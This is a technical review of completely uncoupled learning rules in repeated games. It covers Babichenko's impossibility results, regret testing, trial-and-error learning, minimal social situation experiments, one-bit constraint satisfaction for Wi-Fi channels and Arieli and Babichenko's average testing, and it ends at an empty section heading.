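Completely uncoupled agents see only their own actions and payoffs, so they can't use Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule. Babichenko (2012) proves in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure Nash equilibrium in almost all games that have one. If the agents only need to reach an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, some completely uncoupled rule does converge almost surely.

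*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* explains the difference by noting that a pure equilibrium is a single point, while the ε-equilibria form a set. Agents that keep testing their other actions can stay inside a set but not at a point. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents defect in 99 per cent of rounds and cooperate at random in the rest. Each could gain only about 0.0005 per round by always defecting, so this is an ε-equilibrium for any ε above that.

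### Two agents that move in step

The argument that certainty is impossible can start with an agent that really is alone and has two actions, with payoffs 0.8 and 0.3. This is a one-player game, and a rule that works in almost all games must eventually settle on the action with payoff 0.8. There must then be some finite sequence of tries after which the agent has a positive probability of never using the other action again.

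Two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.3. Neither knows how many agents there are or which one it is, so both follow the same rule. If they happen to try the same actions at the same times, each receives 0.8 whenever it cooperates and 0.3 whenever it defects, as if it were alone. They may then cooperate forever without discovering that defecting while the other cooperates yields 0.95. If a lone agent follows this path with positive probability $p$, two agents follow it together with probability $p^2$, so play has a positive chance of never reaching the only equilibrium.

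For example, each agent could try both actions in random order and then keep the one with the higher payoff. Half the time, they choose the same order and end up cooperating forever. Otherwise, each tries defection against a cooperator and cooperation against a defector, so both end up defecting.

The rule can also fail when the agents' payoffs differ, even if it uses the decimals of those payoffs to make different agents behave differently. There are only countably many finite sequences of tries, so at least one must work for a set of payoff pairs with positive measure. Any two agents with payoffs from that set can follow the same sequence. The payoffs they never see can take any values that keep mutual defection the only equilibrium. The rule therefore fails in a set of games with positive measure, which "almost all games" does not exclude.

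The argument fails if the agents know how many they are, because then they can't mistake the dilemma for a one-player game. It also fails if each agent has an index, because agent 1 and agent 2 can then follow different rules. According to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, Babichenko proved that either piece of information is enough for almost-sure convergence in all generic games that have a pure equilibrium, though neither is enough for all games.

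Agents that aim for the highest welfare have the same problem. In the variant of the dilemma where agent 2 gets 0.9 for cooperating against a defector, two agents in step may settle on mutual cooperation and never reach the outcome with a welfare of 1.85. So completely uncoupled agents that know neither their number nor their indices aren't guaranteed to settle permanently on the highest welfare. The rule of Marden and colleagues avoids this because its agents never stop experimenting. A broadcast bit also avoids it, because an agent that receives bits from others can count the senders.

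### Finite memory

*Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2010), the discussion paper that preceded the article, requires only that the share of rounds in which the agents play a pure equilibrium approach 1, which is weaker than permanent convergence. No single completely uncoupled rule with finite memory achieves even this in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium.

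An agent with finite memory can't lower its rate of experimentation forever, because it would need a counter that grows without limit. If it keeps experimenting at a constant rate, it spends a fixed share of rounds away from equilibrium. If it stops, it may be stuck out of equilibrium, like the two agents in step.

For ε-equilibria, the discussion paper presents a finite-memory rule that succeeds almost surely in generic games. Again, no finite-memory rule can succeed almost surely in every game, but a completely uncoupled rule can still be near equilibrium in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of rounds.

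### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, had already given a rule of this kind for two agents. They describe it with hats and telephone calls. Each agent has a hat full of tickets with actions written on them, and draws a ticket in every round, so the mixture of tickets is its mixed strategy. Occasionally the phone rings, and during the call the agent absent-mindedly picks an action at random instead. After a "day" of $s$ rounds, it computes its average payoff $\hat\alpha$ from the rounds without calls and its average payoff $\hat\alpha_j$ from using action $j$ during calls. If

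$$\hat\alpha_j - \hat\alpha > \tau$$

for some action $j$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance, the agent takes a new hat at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

The difference on the left estimates the agent's regret at not having played $j$ all day. In effect, the agent computes a private bit once a day that records whether it is satisfied, but it needs numerical payoffs to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, regret testing abandons the efficient outcome, mutual cooperation, whenever the agents reach it. Defecting during calls then pays about 0.15 more than usual, so with a tolerance of 0.05 both agents soon take new hats. Under mutual defection, cooperating during calls pays about 0.05 less than usual, so they keep their hats.

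Foster and Young prove that, with suitable parameters, the two agents' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every sufficiently late time. The agents can still leave an equilibrium, so the proof compares how likely they are to leave with how likely they are to enter. Close to equilibrium, the chance that an unlucky sample makes them change hats falls exponentially with the length of the day. Away from equilibrium, at least one agent changes hats with probability above one half, and the chance of drawing a good hat doesn't depend on the length of the day. If the agents move into the good state within two days with probability at least $\rho$ and leave it on any day with probability at most $\theta$, each bad state takes up at most a share $2\theta/\rho$ of the time in the long run, and a long enough day makes this share as small as desired.

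But with two actions per agent and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Foster and Young's bounds require over 54,000 tickets per hat and days of about $7\times 10^{17}$ rounds. These are sufficient conditions, and shorter days may work in practice. The tolerance must also be small in games where one action is almost, but not quite, always a best reply. Foster and Young couldn't prove the result without this condition, but they also didn't find a game where it was needed. They avoid it by tightening all the parameters over time, which gives convergence in probability in every finite two-agent game.

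Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extend the method to any number of agents. In their version, even a satisfied agent occasionally draws a new strategy, and the parameters are tightened in stages. After each stage, an agent searches only near its previous strategy unless it finds a large regret. In generic games, the agents' intended strategies then converge almost surely to an exact Nash equilibrium. This is compatible with Babichenko's theorem because agents that see only their own payoffs must keep sampling their other actions at every stage, so their actual play never settles. The agents also have to change stages together, and *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* conjectures that the method fails if they don't.

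The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent at least proportional to the total number of actions in the game. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that any uncoupled rule, however well designed, needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents to reach an ε-equilibrium in some games where each agent has two actions, if ε is below a certain constant.

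### Trial and error

Under Young's trial-and-error rule, agents compare single payoffs instead of long averages. A content agent occasionally experiments and judges the result against a benchmark payoff. If its payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, another agent must have changed its action. The content agent then becomes hopeful if its payoff rose or watchful if it fell, and waits one more round before reacting. If the payoff is still high, it raises its benchmark, and if the payoff is still low, it becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks actions at random until it accepts one, and it is more likely to accept an action with a higher payoff.

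Agents that follow this rule and experiment rarely enough play a pure equilibrium in nearly all rounds of any interdependent game that has one. With two agents, the game doesn't need to be interdependent. Babichenko showed that with more than two agents, no completely uncoupled rule can lead them to play a pure equilibrium in nearly all rounds of every game that has one.

The way discontent agents decide to settle down can affect which equilibrium the agents play. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* reports simulations of a game with two pure equilibria, which pay (2, 2) and (1, 4). The agents spent about 47, 72 or 12 per cent of the time at the first equilibrium, depending on which of three acceptance formulas they used. All three formulas meet the conditions of Young's theorem, which doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

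### What average play can reach

Agents that see only their own payoffs can reach a weaker target much faster. Let $q(a)$ be the share of rounds spent on joint action $a$. Agent $i$ has no regret for a fixed action $b$ if

$$\sum_a q(a)\,u_i(b,a_{-i}) \le \sum_a q(a)\,u_i(a),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The left side is what the agent would have averaged by always playing $b$, if the others had acted as they did. If the inequality holds for every agent and every fixed action, $q$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. So if every agent's rule drives its average regret to zero, average play approaches the set of these equilibria.

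Correlated equilibrium also requires that an agent not gain by replacing one of its actions with another only in the rounds where it played the first. In Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, an agent switches to another action with probability proportional to its average regret for not having made that replacement in the past. Average play then converges almost surely to the set of correlated equilibria. The original rule requires an agent to know its payoff function and the others' actions, but a modified version estimates the regrets from received payoffs alone. Germano and Lugosi note that for correlated equilibria the number of rounds need only grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a factor logarithmic in the number of actions.

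Average play can approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria while short-run behaviour stays far from it for long periods. The set may also contain no efficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a payoff at least 0.05 higher than cooperation whatever the other agent does. Any agent that cooperates in a fixed share of rounds therefore has regret, and the only coarse correlated equilibrium is permanent mutual defection. If both agents follow no-regret rules, their average payoffs fall to 0.3.

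Correlation helps in other games, but agents that see only their own payoffs choose independently in each round. Borowski and colleagues point out that such agents can't produce a correlated joint strategy without a common random signal. In one of their examples, two joint actions each pay one agent 0.85 and the other 0.75, with agent 1 favoured in one and agent 2 in the other. Neither is a Nash equilibrium, because the agent getting 0.75 could get 1 by switching, which would leave the other with 0. If both agents use the same fair coin toss to choose between the two joint actions, each averages 0.8. An agent that ignored the coin and always played the action that can pay it 1 would average 0.5. If the agents tossed separate coins, they would miscoordinate half the time and average 0.4 each.

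Borowski and colleagues give all agents the same random number in every round. An agent's strategy divides the range of this number into equal parts and assigns an action to each. The agents test each strategy over a long phase, and their mood, either content or discontent, controls how much they experiment. If some of the available strategies form a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents play the equilibrium with the highest welfare most of the time, provided that the game is interdependent and they experiment rarely enough. In simulations of the example, the agents spent 9 per cent of the second half of each run in the efficient equilibrium at an experimentation rate of 0.15, and 87 per cent at a rate of 0.01. At the lower rate, the theorem would require phases of more than $10^{10}$ rounds, but the simulations used a looser tolerance, which allows shorter phases.

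Agents that only want the highest welfare don't need the coin, since both joint actions already have a welfare of 1.6. The coin makes the outcome stable against agents that ignore it, though not against an agent that watches the coin and deviates only when it would get 0.75. It carries no information about anybody's payoffs, unlike a satisfaction bit. (Broadcast satisfaction bits could serve both purposes if agents draw them at random, because everyone sees the same draws.)

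### "Almost all games" and payoffs of 0 and 1

A statement about almost all games can ignore any set of games with measure zero. In a weaker sense, *almost all* also allows exceptions that are rare but have positive measure. For example, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many agents, a simple rule based on best replies reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the generic games that have one.

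A game between two agents with two actions each has eight payoffs, so it is a point in an eight-dimensional cube. The games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1 are the cube's 256 corners, which together have measure zero. So a rule that works in almost all games may fail in every one of these, and an impossibility theorem for almost all games doesn't show that rules must fail in them.

Ties are unavoidable at the corners, because each agent has four payoffs and each payoff is either 0 or 1. An agent whose payoffs all differ can identify the joint action from the payoff it receives. If it receives 0.25 again, it knows that no agent has changed its action. A single bit can't distinguish four joint actions. In 16 of the 256 games, though, neither agent's two actions give it equal payoffs against the same action of the other agent, so a looser definition of "generic" may still include these games. With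 three actions per agent, every game with payoffs of 0 and 1 has a tie of this kind.

The prisoner's dilemma with a satisfaction threshold of 0.5 becomes the following game.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Since no agent can change its own bit, every outcome is an equilibrium, so a guarantee of reaching one is useless. In regret testing, an agent gets the same bits on average during calls as between them, so it has no reason to change its hat. If both agents draw their first strategies uniformly at random, each is satisfied in half of all rounds on average, which is no better than picking actions at random forever.

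In Germano and Lugosi's method for games that aren't generic, each agent adds a tiny random amount to each of its payoffs and plays as if the new payoffs were real. The new game is generic with probability 1, and its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original. But in the game above, the random additions alone determine which action an agent prefers. On average, both agents are satisfied only a quarter of the time.

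The argument about agents in step also no longer works. Two agents that see 1 whenever both cooperate and 0 whenever both defect may again settle on mutual cooperation. This refuted the rule in the original dilemma, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when the bits are the payoffs, so there is no contradiction. No-regret rules don't help either, because every sequence of play has zero regret in this game, including one in which both agents defect forever and neither is ever satisfied.

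## Reward or punishment as the only feedback: the minimal social situation

Regret testing and no-regret rules are useless in a game where each agent's bit depends only on the other agent's action. People have played this game in psychology laboratories since 1956, and some pairs learn to satisfy each other without knowing they are playing with anyone. Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory devised the experiment and called it the minimal social situation. They wanted to explain social interaction through reward and punishment alone, without appealing to awareness or understanding.

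### Two buttons and a shock

*Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation* (Siegel, 1976) describes the original design. Two college students sat in separate booths, each with two buttons, a counter for points and electrodes on one hand. The experimenters asked each student to score as many points as possible. One button gave the other student a point, and the second gave them a shock. Neither student could affect his or her own score, and each believed that nobody else was taking part.

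When the shock was twice as strong as the weakest one the student could feel, students chose the point button about 65 per cent of the time by the end. When it was only 1.1 times as strong, they didn't learn. Sidowski and colleagues thought a weak shock gave students too little reason to change buttons. In a 1957 follow-up, Sidowski found that students also learned when they received points but no shocks. Those who received only shocks didn't learn and just pressed less often.

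In both experiments, students pressed whenever they liked. Kelley and colleagues (1962) divided the game into rounds and compared pairs that pressed simultaneously with pairs that took turns. Among pairs that didn't know about each other, simultaneous play worked better. Taking turns also delays feedback, but the delay made no apparent difference in a control group that pressed simultaneously and got delayed feedback. Some pairs knew that they controlled each other's points, though not which button did what. They did clearly better than the uninformed pairs. They reached mutual reward as often when taking turns as when pressing together, but taking turns was slower.

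Many pairs never reached stable mutual reward. In two of Kelley's conditions, 11 of 30 and 12 of 22 pairs reached it. Rabinowitz, Kelley and Rosenblatt (1966) asked players to predict which of two lights would come on, while the partner's presses secretly controlled the lights. Only 3 of 20 pairs succeeded.

Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* that the minimal social situation is a prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs reduced to 0 and 1, the same game that a satisfaction threshold of 0.5 produces. Every outcome is an equilibrium, so the players can fail only by not reaching the efficient one, mutual reward.

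### Stay if rewarded, switch if punished

Thibaut and Kelley suggested in 1959 that players press the same button again after a reward and switch buttons after a punishment. Coleman, Colman and Thomas (1990) worked out what this rule does in larger groups, where $n$ players sit in a ring and each rewards or punishes the next.

Write $x_i = 1$ if agent $i$ harms its neighbour, agent $i+1$, and $x_i = 0$ if it rewards that neighbour. Agent $i$ receives a punishment exactly when $x_{i-1} = 1$, and then it switches, which adds 1 to its own value modulo 2. After a reward it adds nothing. Both cases fit one formula:

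$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + x_{i-1}(t) \pmod 2.$$

With two agents, both new values equal $x_1 + x_2$, so after one update the agents do the same thing. After a second update, each value is twice the same number, which is 0 modulo 2. The pair therefore reaches mutual reward within two updates from any start. For example, $(1,0)$ leads to $(1,1)$ and then to $(0,0)$.

Three agents that start with one harmful press never get there:

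$$(1,0,0) \to (1,1,0) \to (1,0,1) \to (0,1,1) \to (1,1,0) \to \cdots$$

In this cycle each agent gets a reward in one round out of three. Pressing at random would give it one in every two.

The same thing happens in every ring with an odd number of agents. Each old value contributes to exactly two new values, so the number of harmful presses is always even after the first round. Mutual reward can only follow a round in which $x_i = x_{i-1}$ for every agent, so that all of them help or all of them harm. In an odd ring, universal harm means an odd number of harmful presses, so it can only occur in the first round. The group therefore succeeds only if all its members happen to begin alike, which has probability 1 in 4 for three agents and 1 in 16 for five.

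If the number of agents is a power of two, the group always succeeds. After two rounds, agent $i$'s value is $x_i + 2x_{i-1} + x_{i-2}$ in terms of the starting values, and the middle term vanishes modulo 2. Two rounds therefore work like one round with a neighbour two seats away. Four rounds work like one round with a neighbour four seats away, and in general, after $2^k$ rounds,

$$x_i(2^k) = x_i(0) + x_{i-2^k}(0) \pmod 2.$$

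In a ring of $2^k$ agents, the agent $2^k$ seats back is agent $i$ itself, so the sum is 0. Four agents that start from $(1,0,0,0)$ pass through $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$, and then they all reward each other. With other even numbers of agents, success depends on the start. Coleman, Colman and Thomas found that six agents succeed from only 4 of their 64 possible starts.

The formula also explains why agents that take turns cannot reach mutual reward unless they start there. Suppose A is helping B, but B has just punished A. A switches to harming B, so B switches to helping A. A now has a reward and keeps harming B, so B switches back to harming A. A then returns to helping B, B keeps harming A, and the cycle, which Jones and Gerard described in 1967, repeats. When only one agent moves, a second move by the same agent would restore the old position, so two different positions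 never lead to the same next one. Mutual reward leads to itself, so no other position can lead to it. With simultaneous moves, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both lead to $(1,1)$, where each agent harms the other, and from there both switch to helping.

### What people do

If people followed the rule, groups of four would succeed quickly and most groups of three would fail. Kelley and colleagues ran 28 groups of three and 14 groups of four, and the share of helpful presses stayed close to 50 per cent in both sizes. Smith and Murdoch (1970) found the reverse of the prediction. Eleven of their 32 groups of three reached stable mutual reward, and none of their 32 groups of four did. Smith and Murdoch had expected smaller groups to do better because fewer people have to get it right at the same time.

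Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment on networked computers, where players received either 5 pence or nothing after each press. Their 85 students played 200 rounds in groups of two, three, four or six, and none guessed that other people were involved. In pairs, the share of helpful presses rose from 57 per cent in the first 50 rounds to 67 per cent in the last 50, but it showed no upward trend in larger groups. Telling a new set of players that their computers were linked didn't help, and neither did raising the stakes to a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence in groups of three and four. In another version, players could talk every ten rounds and learned after round 30 that they affected each other's payoffs. Two of the five groups of three then worked out the solution and cooperated perfectly.

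The students mostly followed the rule after a reward, but not after a round without one. Students in pairs changed buttons after 29 per cent of rewards at first and 16 per cent by the end. After a round without a reward, players in groups of every size stayed about as often as they switched. Colman and colleagues simulated agents that break the rule 20 per cent of the time after a reward and 50 per cent after no reward, with both error rates halving every 200 rounds. Simulated pairs improved from 54 to 67 per cent, while groups of four stayed near 50. The researchers chose these error rates to fit the data, so the match for pairs is weak evidence for the model. But the same rates account for the failure of the groups of four, which the exact rule does not predict.

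Errors disrupt larger rings more. After one wrong press, a pair needs two rounds to return to mutual reward and a ring of four needs four, if nobody errs again. If each member errs after 20 per cent of rewards, the probability that everyone repeats a helpful press is 0.64 in a pair and 0.41 in a ring of four.

Children did not clearly follow the rule either. Siegel tested 19 pairs from the first three grades of school, and ten pairs learned to reward each other without help. Their adherence to the rule started near 50 per cent and did not rise significantly. Of five other pairs that heard the rule explained, four cooperated immediately.

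### Switching at random

Tossing a coin after a punishment departs from the rule, but it can free groups that would stay in a cycle if they followed the rule exactly. The students' behaviour did harm because they switched after a reward.

One randomized version of the rule has been proved to lead groups of every size to cooperate. *Evolution of Cooperation Without Awareness in Minimal Social Situations* (Colman, 2005) discusses this form of learning, and the later paper by Colman and colleagues reports the theorem. Agents help whenever the exact rule prescribes helping. When it prescribes harming, they harm with probability $p$ and otherwise help. Each agent therefore helps with probability at least $1-p$ in every round, regardless of what happened before, so eventually all of them help in the same round and continue to help from then on. But an agent can only follow this rule if it knows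 which button helps its neighbour, which participants in the experiments did not know.

In *Simple Decentralized Algorithm for Coordination Games*, Mihaylov, Tuyls and Nowé propose a rule that doesn't need this knowledge. Their agents meet in pairs and get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. An agent keeps its action after a 1 and switches with probability $\alpha$ after a 0, where $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. They call the rule win-stay, lose-probabilistic-shift and designed it for wireless sensors with very little memory. Two mismatched agents that both switched every time would swap actions forever, but random switching lets one switch while the other stays. Once all agents use the same action, none switches again. In early experiments on rings, fully connected networks and networks with a few heavily connected hubs, the rule reached agreement faster than Q-learning,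 a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action.

The rule also works on the reward ring, for any number of agents. When an agent harms a neighbour that was helping, there is a positive chance that the neighbour switches to harming while every agent already doing harm continues. Repeated switches of this kind can spread harm around the whole ring. Every agent is then punished, and with probability $\alpha^n$ all $n$ agents switch together and reach mutual reward. This sequence is possible from every position, so the group eventually reaches mutual reward with probability 1.

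Ending all harm can take many rounds. From $(1,0,0)$, three agents need 58 rounds on average with $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 19 with $\alpha = 0.8$. A pair that starts from $(1,0)$ needs an average of 10 rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with two under the exact rule. An agent that harms its neighbour stops only after being punished, so however large the group, all harm can end only if every agent harmed its neighbour in the previous round. With ten agents and $\alpha = 0.5$, this universal punishment must occur 1,024 times on average before all ten switch at once.

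### One bit per Wi-Fi router

*Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction* (Duffy, Bordenave and Leith, 2011) applies random switching to a much wider class of problems. Its main example is a set of Wi-Fi routers in neighbouring homes, each of which must pick a radio channel. Routers can interfere with each other at distances too great for them to exchange messages. A router therefore can't identify its neighbours or their channels, and can only measure whether its own channel is clear.

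In general, there are $N$ agents with $D$ actions each, and a list of constraints that a joint action either meets or breaks. Each agent sees a single bit, which is 1 if the joint action meets every constraint that the agent's own choice can affect. The agent keeps a probability $p_j$ for each action $j$, with all of them equal at first, and repeats three steps:

- It draws an action from these probabilities and looks at its bit.
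- If the bit is 1, it gives that action a probability of 1, so it will repeat it in the next round.
- If the bit is 0, it multiplies every $p_j$ by $1-b$ and adds $a/(D-1+a/b)$ to the action it has just used and $b/(D-1+a/b)$ to each of the others.

The parameters $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. A small $a$ makes the agent avoid the action that has just failed, and a small $b$ makes it forget slowly. In the experiments the two are equal, and the update for a 0 becomes

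$$p_j \leftarrow (1-b)\,p_j + \frac{b}{D}.$$

With two actions and $b = 0.1$, an agent that has a satisfactory action still repeats it with probability 0.95 after one 0, and with probability 0.905 after two 0s in a row, so a brief disturbance by a neighbour is unlikely to make the agent switch.

Duffy and colleagues prove that if some joint action meets all the constraints, the agents find one with probability 1 and then stay there. Their proof picks one solution and asks how the agents might stumble into it. A dissatisfied agent chooses any given action with probability at least

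$$\gamma = \frac{\min(a,b)}{D-1+a/b},$$

so in each round there is some chance that all dissatisfied agents move to their part of the solution, while the satisfied ones stay where they are. If a constraint is still broken, at least one agent involved in it hasn't yet moved to its part, and that agent is now dissatisfied and can move next. After at most $N-1$ such rounds, everyone is satisfied. If the lucky sequence breaks off, the agents can start another one from wherever they are. With probability above $1-\epsilon$, the search takes fewer than

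$$N\,\gamma^{-N(N+1)/2}\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$$

rounds.

Duffy and colleagues simulated the method using the locations of 81 real access points around a street corner in Manhattan, each with 11 channels to choose from. Nearby access points had to keep up to three channels apart, depending on distance. The bound for that network exceeds $10^{6700}$ rounds, but in 12,000 simulated runs the median was 21 rounds, and 95 per cent of runs finished within 98. At ten seconds per round, the median is less than four minutes. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the bound is far too high.

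They also tried random $k$-SAT, a standard benchmark for search algorithms. Each of $N$ variables is true or false, and each constraint is a random clause of $k$ conditions, at least one of which must hold. For $k=3$, a clause might be "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Problems get harder as the number of clauses per variable increases, and for $k=3$ they are very unlikely to have a solution above an estimated 4.27 clauses per variable. The agents still found solutions at 4.20 with 100 variables. For a fixed number of clauses per variable, the median number of rounds grew no faster than linearly with the number of variables, in tests with up to about a thousand variables.

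WalkSAT, a well-known central algorithm that can see which clauses fail, took about as many steps as the one-bit agents up to 3.9 clauses per variable. Beyond that, its time shot up much faster than theirs. The comparison flatters the agents somewhat, since WalkSAT changes one variable per step while all dissatisfied agents can move in the same round. Even so, the result is striking for agents that exchange no messages at all. (If a problem has no solution, they search forever, because no agent's bit can reveal that the task is impossible.)

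The proof requires every agent to see whether the constraints it affects are met. This condition fails completely on the reward ring, because an agent's button affects only its neighbour's reward, which the agent never sees. Wireless networks have a milder version of this problem when one transmitter drowns out another without detecting any interference itself. *Learning-Based Constraint Satisfaction With Sensing Restrictions* (Checco and Leith, 2012) studies such one-way interference in graph colouring, where agents in conflict must choose different colours, which represent channels.

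Checco and Leith prove that the same algorithm still succeeds with probability 1 if at least one agent in each conflicting pair notices the conflict and a chain of noticing runs from every agent to every other. An agent that unknowingly causes a conflict is then eventually affected by it, because the agent it disturbs changes colour, which disturbs another agent, and so on until the disturbance reaches the one that caused it. In their simulations of random networks, one-way interference slowed the search only a little. Their theorem covers colouring and not the reward ring, but harm travels round the ring in the same way, and the argument above for random switching also applies to the algorithm of Duffy and colleagues.

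### What a fixed threshold hides

Under all these rules, the agents look for a joint action that satisfies everybody. If there are several, they stop at the first one they find, which may be much worse than another. A cleverer rule cannot fix this as long as the bit comes from a fixed threshold. This argument is original to this report.

Two agents each choose X or Y, and a payoff of at least 0.5 satisfies them. In game 1 their payoffs are as follows.

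| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays X | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Agent 1 plays Y | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Game 2 is the same except that (X, X) gives each agent 0.6 and (Y, Y) gives each agent 0.9. The highest welfare is 1.8 in both games, but it comes from (X, X) in game 1 and from (Y, Y) in game 2. In both games, the agents see two 1s if their actions match and two 0s if they don't.

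Under a bit-only rule, agent $i$'s strategy depends only on its own past actions and bits:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, b_i(\tau)\}_{\tau<t}\big).$$

Before the first round the agents have received no feedback, so they choose each joint action with the same probability in game 1 and game 2. Each joint action produces the same bits in both games, so every history after that round is equally likely in both, and the agents respond to it in the same way in the next round. By induction, every sequence of play has the same probability in both games.

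The expected shares of rounds spent at (X, X) and (Y, Y) add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the games the agents spend at most half of their rounds, in expectation, at the best outcome. A round at (X, X) adds 0.6 to the regret in game 2, a round at (Y, Y) adds 0.6 to the regret in game 1, and a mismatch adds 1.6 in both. The regrets in the two games therefore add up to at least $0.6\,T$ for any number of rounds $T$, so the expected regret in at least one game is at least $0.3\,T$.

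The argument holds even if the rule uses random moves and unlimited memory, and even if it differs from one agent to the other. It also holds if the agents send each other their bits or watch each other's actions, because these too look the same in both games. The three-game argument against uncoupled rules with finite recall did not rule out longer memories or goals weaker than permanent convergence, but neither helps here. Aiming for Pareto efficiency as an easier target than welfare doesn't help either, since the outcome that pays 0.6 to each agent is not Pareto-efficient. The argument fails for agents that see their own payoffs, because they can tell 0.9 from 0.6.

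A threshold of 0.7 would separate these two games, because only the best outcome would satisfy any agent. But if the payoffs of 0.9 and 0.6 were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, every payoff would be below 0.7, and the agents would receive only 0s in both games. Whatever the threshold, at least one side of it has room for two different payoffs, and swapping them changes which outcome is best without changing any of the bits.

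One-bit feedback can distinguish a payoff of 0.9 from one of 0.6 in two ways. The threshold can move, for instance by following the agent's average payoff, so that 0.6 stops being satisfactory once the agent has often received 0.9. Or the bit can be random, as in SBC-PE, with a 1 more likely the higher the payoff, so that the agent can tell 0.9 from 0.6 by counting the 1s. In both cases, whatever produces the bit must measure the payoff as a number, even if the agent never sees that number. Random bits also require a different kind of rule, because even the best outcome here sometimes produces a 0, and agents that switch after a 0 would keep leaving that outcome.

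## Average testing: being satisfied means beating one's own average

A fixed threshold of 0.5 can't separate an outcome that pays 0.9 from one that pays 0.6. Arieli and Babichenko (2011), in *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary*, let the threshold follow each agent's own past payoffs. Their agents play in blocks of $k$ rounds, and each agent enters a block with a list of $k$ actions, one per round. After block $n$, the agent compares its average payoff in that block, $u_n$, with its average over all blocks so far, $x_n$. It is satisfied if

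$$u_n > x_n + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed margin. A satisfied agent repeats the same list in the next block. A dissatisfied one draws a new list at random, with every list equally likely.

The rule is completely uncoupled. Each agent acts only on one yes-or-no answer per block, but it needs numerical payoffs to work out that answer. It also has to count the blocks to update its average, so it needs more than a fixed amount of memory.

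In the two games that agents with a fixed threshold could not tell apart, agents that reach the outcome with payoff 0.6 now stay there only until their averages come within $\varepsilon$ of 0.6, and then both draw again. They eventually reach the outcome with payoff 0.9, and their averages rise until 0.6 no longer satisfies them.

### Why cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma

With blocks of one round, a margin of 0.01, and averages between 0.3 and 0.79, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma is satisfied exactly when the other cooperates, as in the two-button experiment. Starting from a round in which only one agent defects, the agents take ten rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, which they then repeat while their averages rise toward 0.8.

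When one agent's average passes 0.79, a payoff of 0.8 no longer satisfies it. It draws again and may defect, which gives it a payoff of 0.95. But the other agent now gets 0.25, so it draws again and soon defects as well. Both then get 0.3 and start searching. Payoffs during these departures from cooperation average less than 0.79, so they lower the agent's average until cooperation satisfies it again. After many rounds, a short departure hardly changes the average, and both agents' averages stay a little below 0.8.

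Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, described the same mechanism earlier for agents with fixed aspirations. They compare it to a trigger strategy, in which an agent deliberately punishes a defector, but their agents react only to their own disappointing payoffs. Regret testing lacks this protection.

Average testing also handles the variant in which agent 2 gets 0.9 for cooperating against a defector. Once agent 1's average nears 0.8, agent 1 tries defecting, and this time agent 2 is satisfied too and keeps cooperating.

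### The theorem and the length of a block

Arieli and Babichenko prove their result for two agents with any finite number of actions. The game must be generic, which here means that no two joint actions give the same pair of payoffs and no three pairs lie on a straight line. If the blocks are long enough, the agents' average payoffs converge almost surely to within $3\varepsilon$ of the set of pairs that are both Pareto-efficient and individually rational. With payoffs between 0 and 1, "long enough" means

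$$k > \max\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{8}{\alpha\delta}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest distance between two of the game's payoff pairs, plotted as points in the plane, and $\alpha$ is the smallest angle, in radians, that any three of them form. Blocks must therefore be longer when the margin is smaller, or when some payoff pairs nearly coincide or nearly line up. The same block length can work for many games, since blocks of more than $8/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for every game in which $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are at least $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that means more than 3,200 rounds.

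The two agents may use different margins. They may also use different block lengths, as long as the greatest common divisor of the two lengths is above the bound.

The efficient set includes averages that the agents can reach only by alternating between joint actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it runs from (0.8, 0.8) almost to (0.94, 0.3), where one agent defects alone in about nine rounds out of ten, and the same range exists with the agents' roles swapped. Welfare falls from 1.6 to about 1.24 along this line, and the theorem doesn't determine where on it the averages end up. Arieli and Babichenko also show that with a small enough margin and long enough blocks, agents spend nearly all rounds on Pareto-efficient joint actions, which in the dilemma are all joint actions except mutual defection.

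Even so, two agents that exchange no messages can reach Pareto efficiency with probability 1 in almost all games. Babichenko's own impossibility theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns play that settles permanently on a Nash equilibrium, whereas under average testing only the averages converge and the agents never stop searching.

### Two games where single rounds fail

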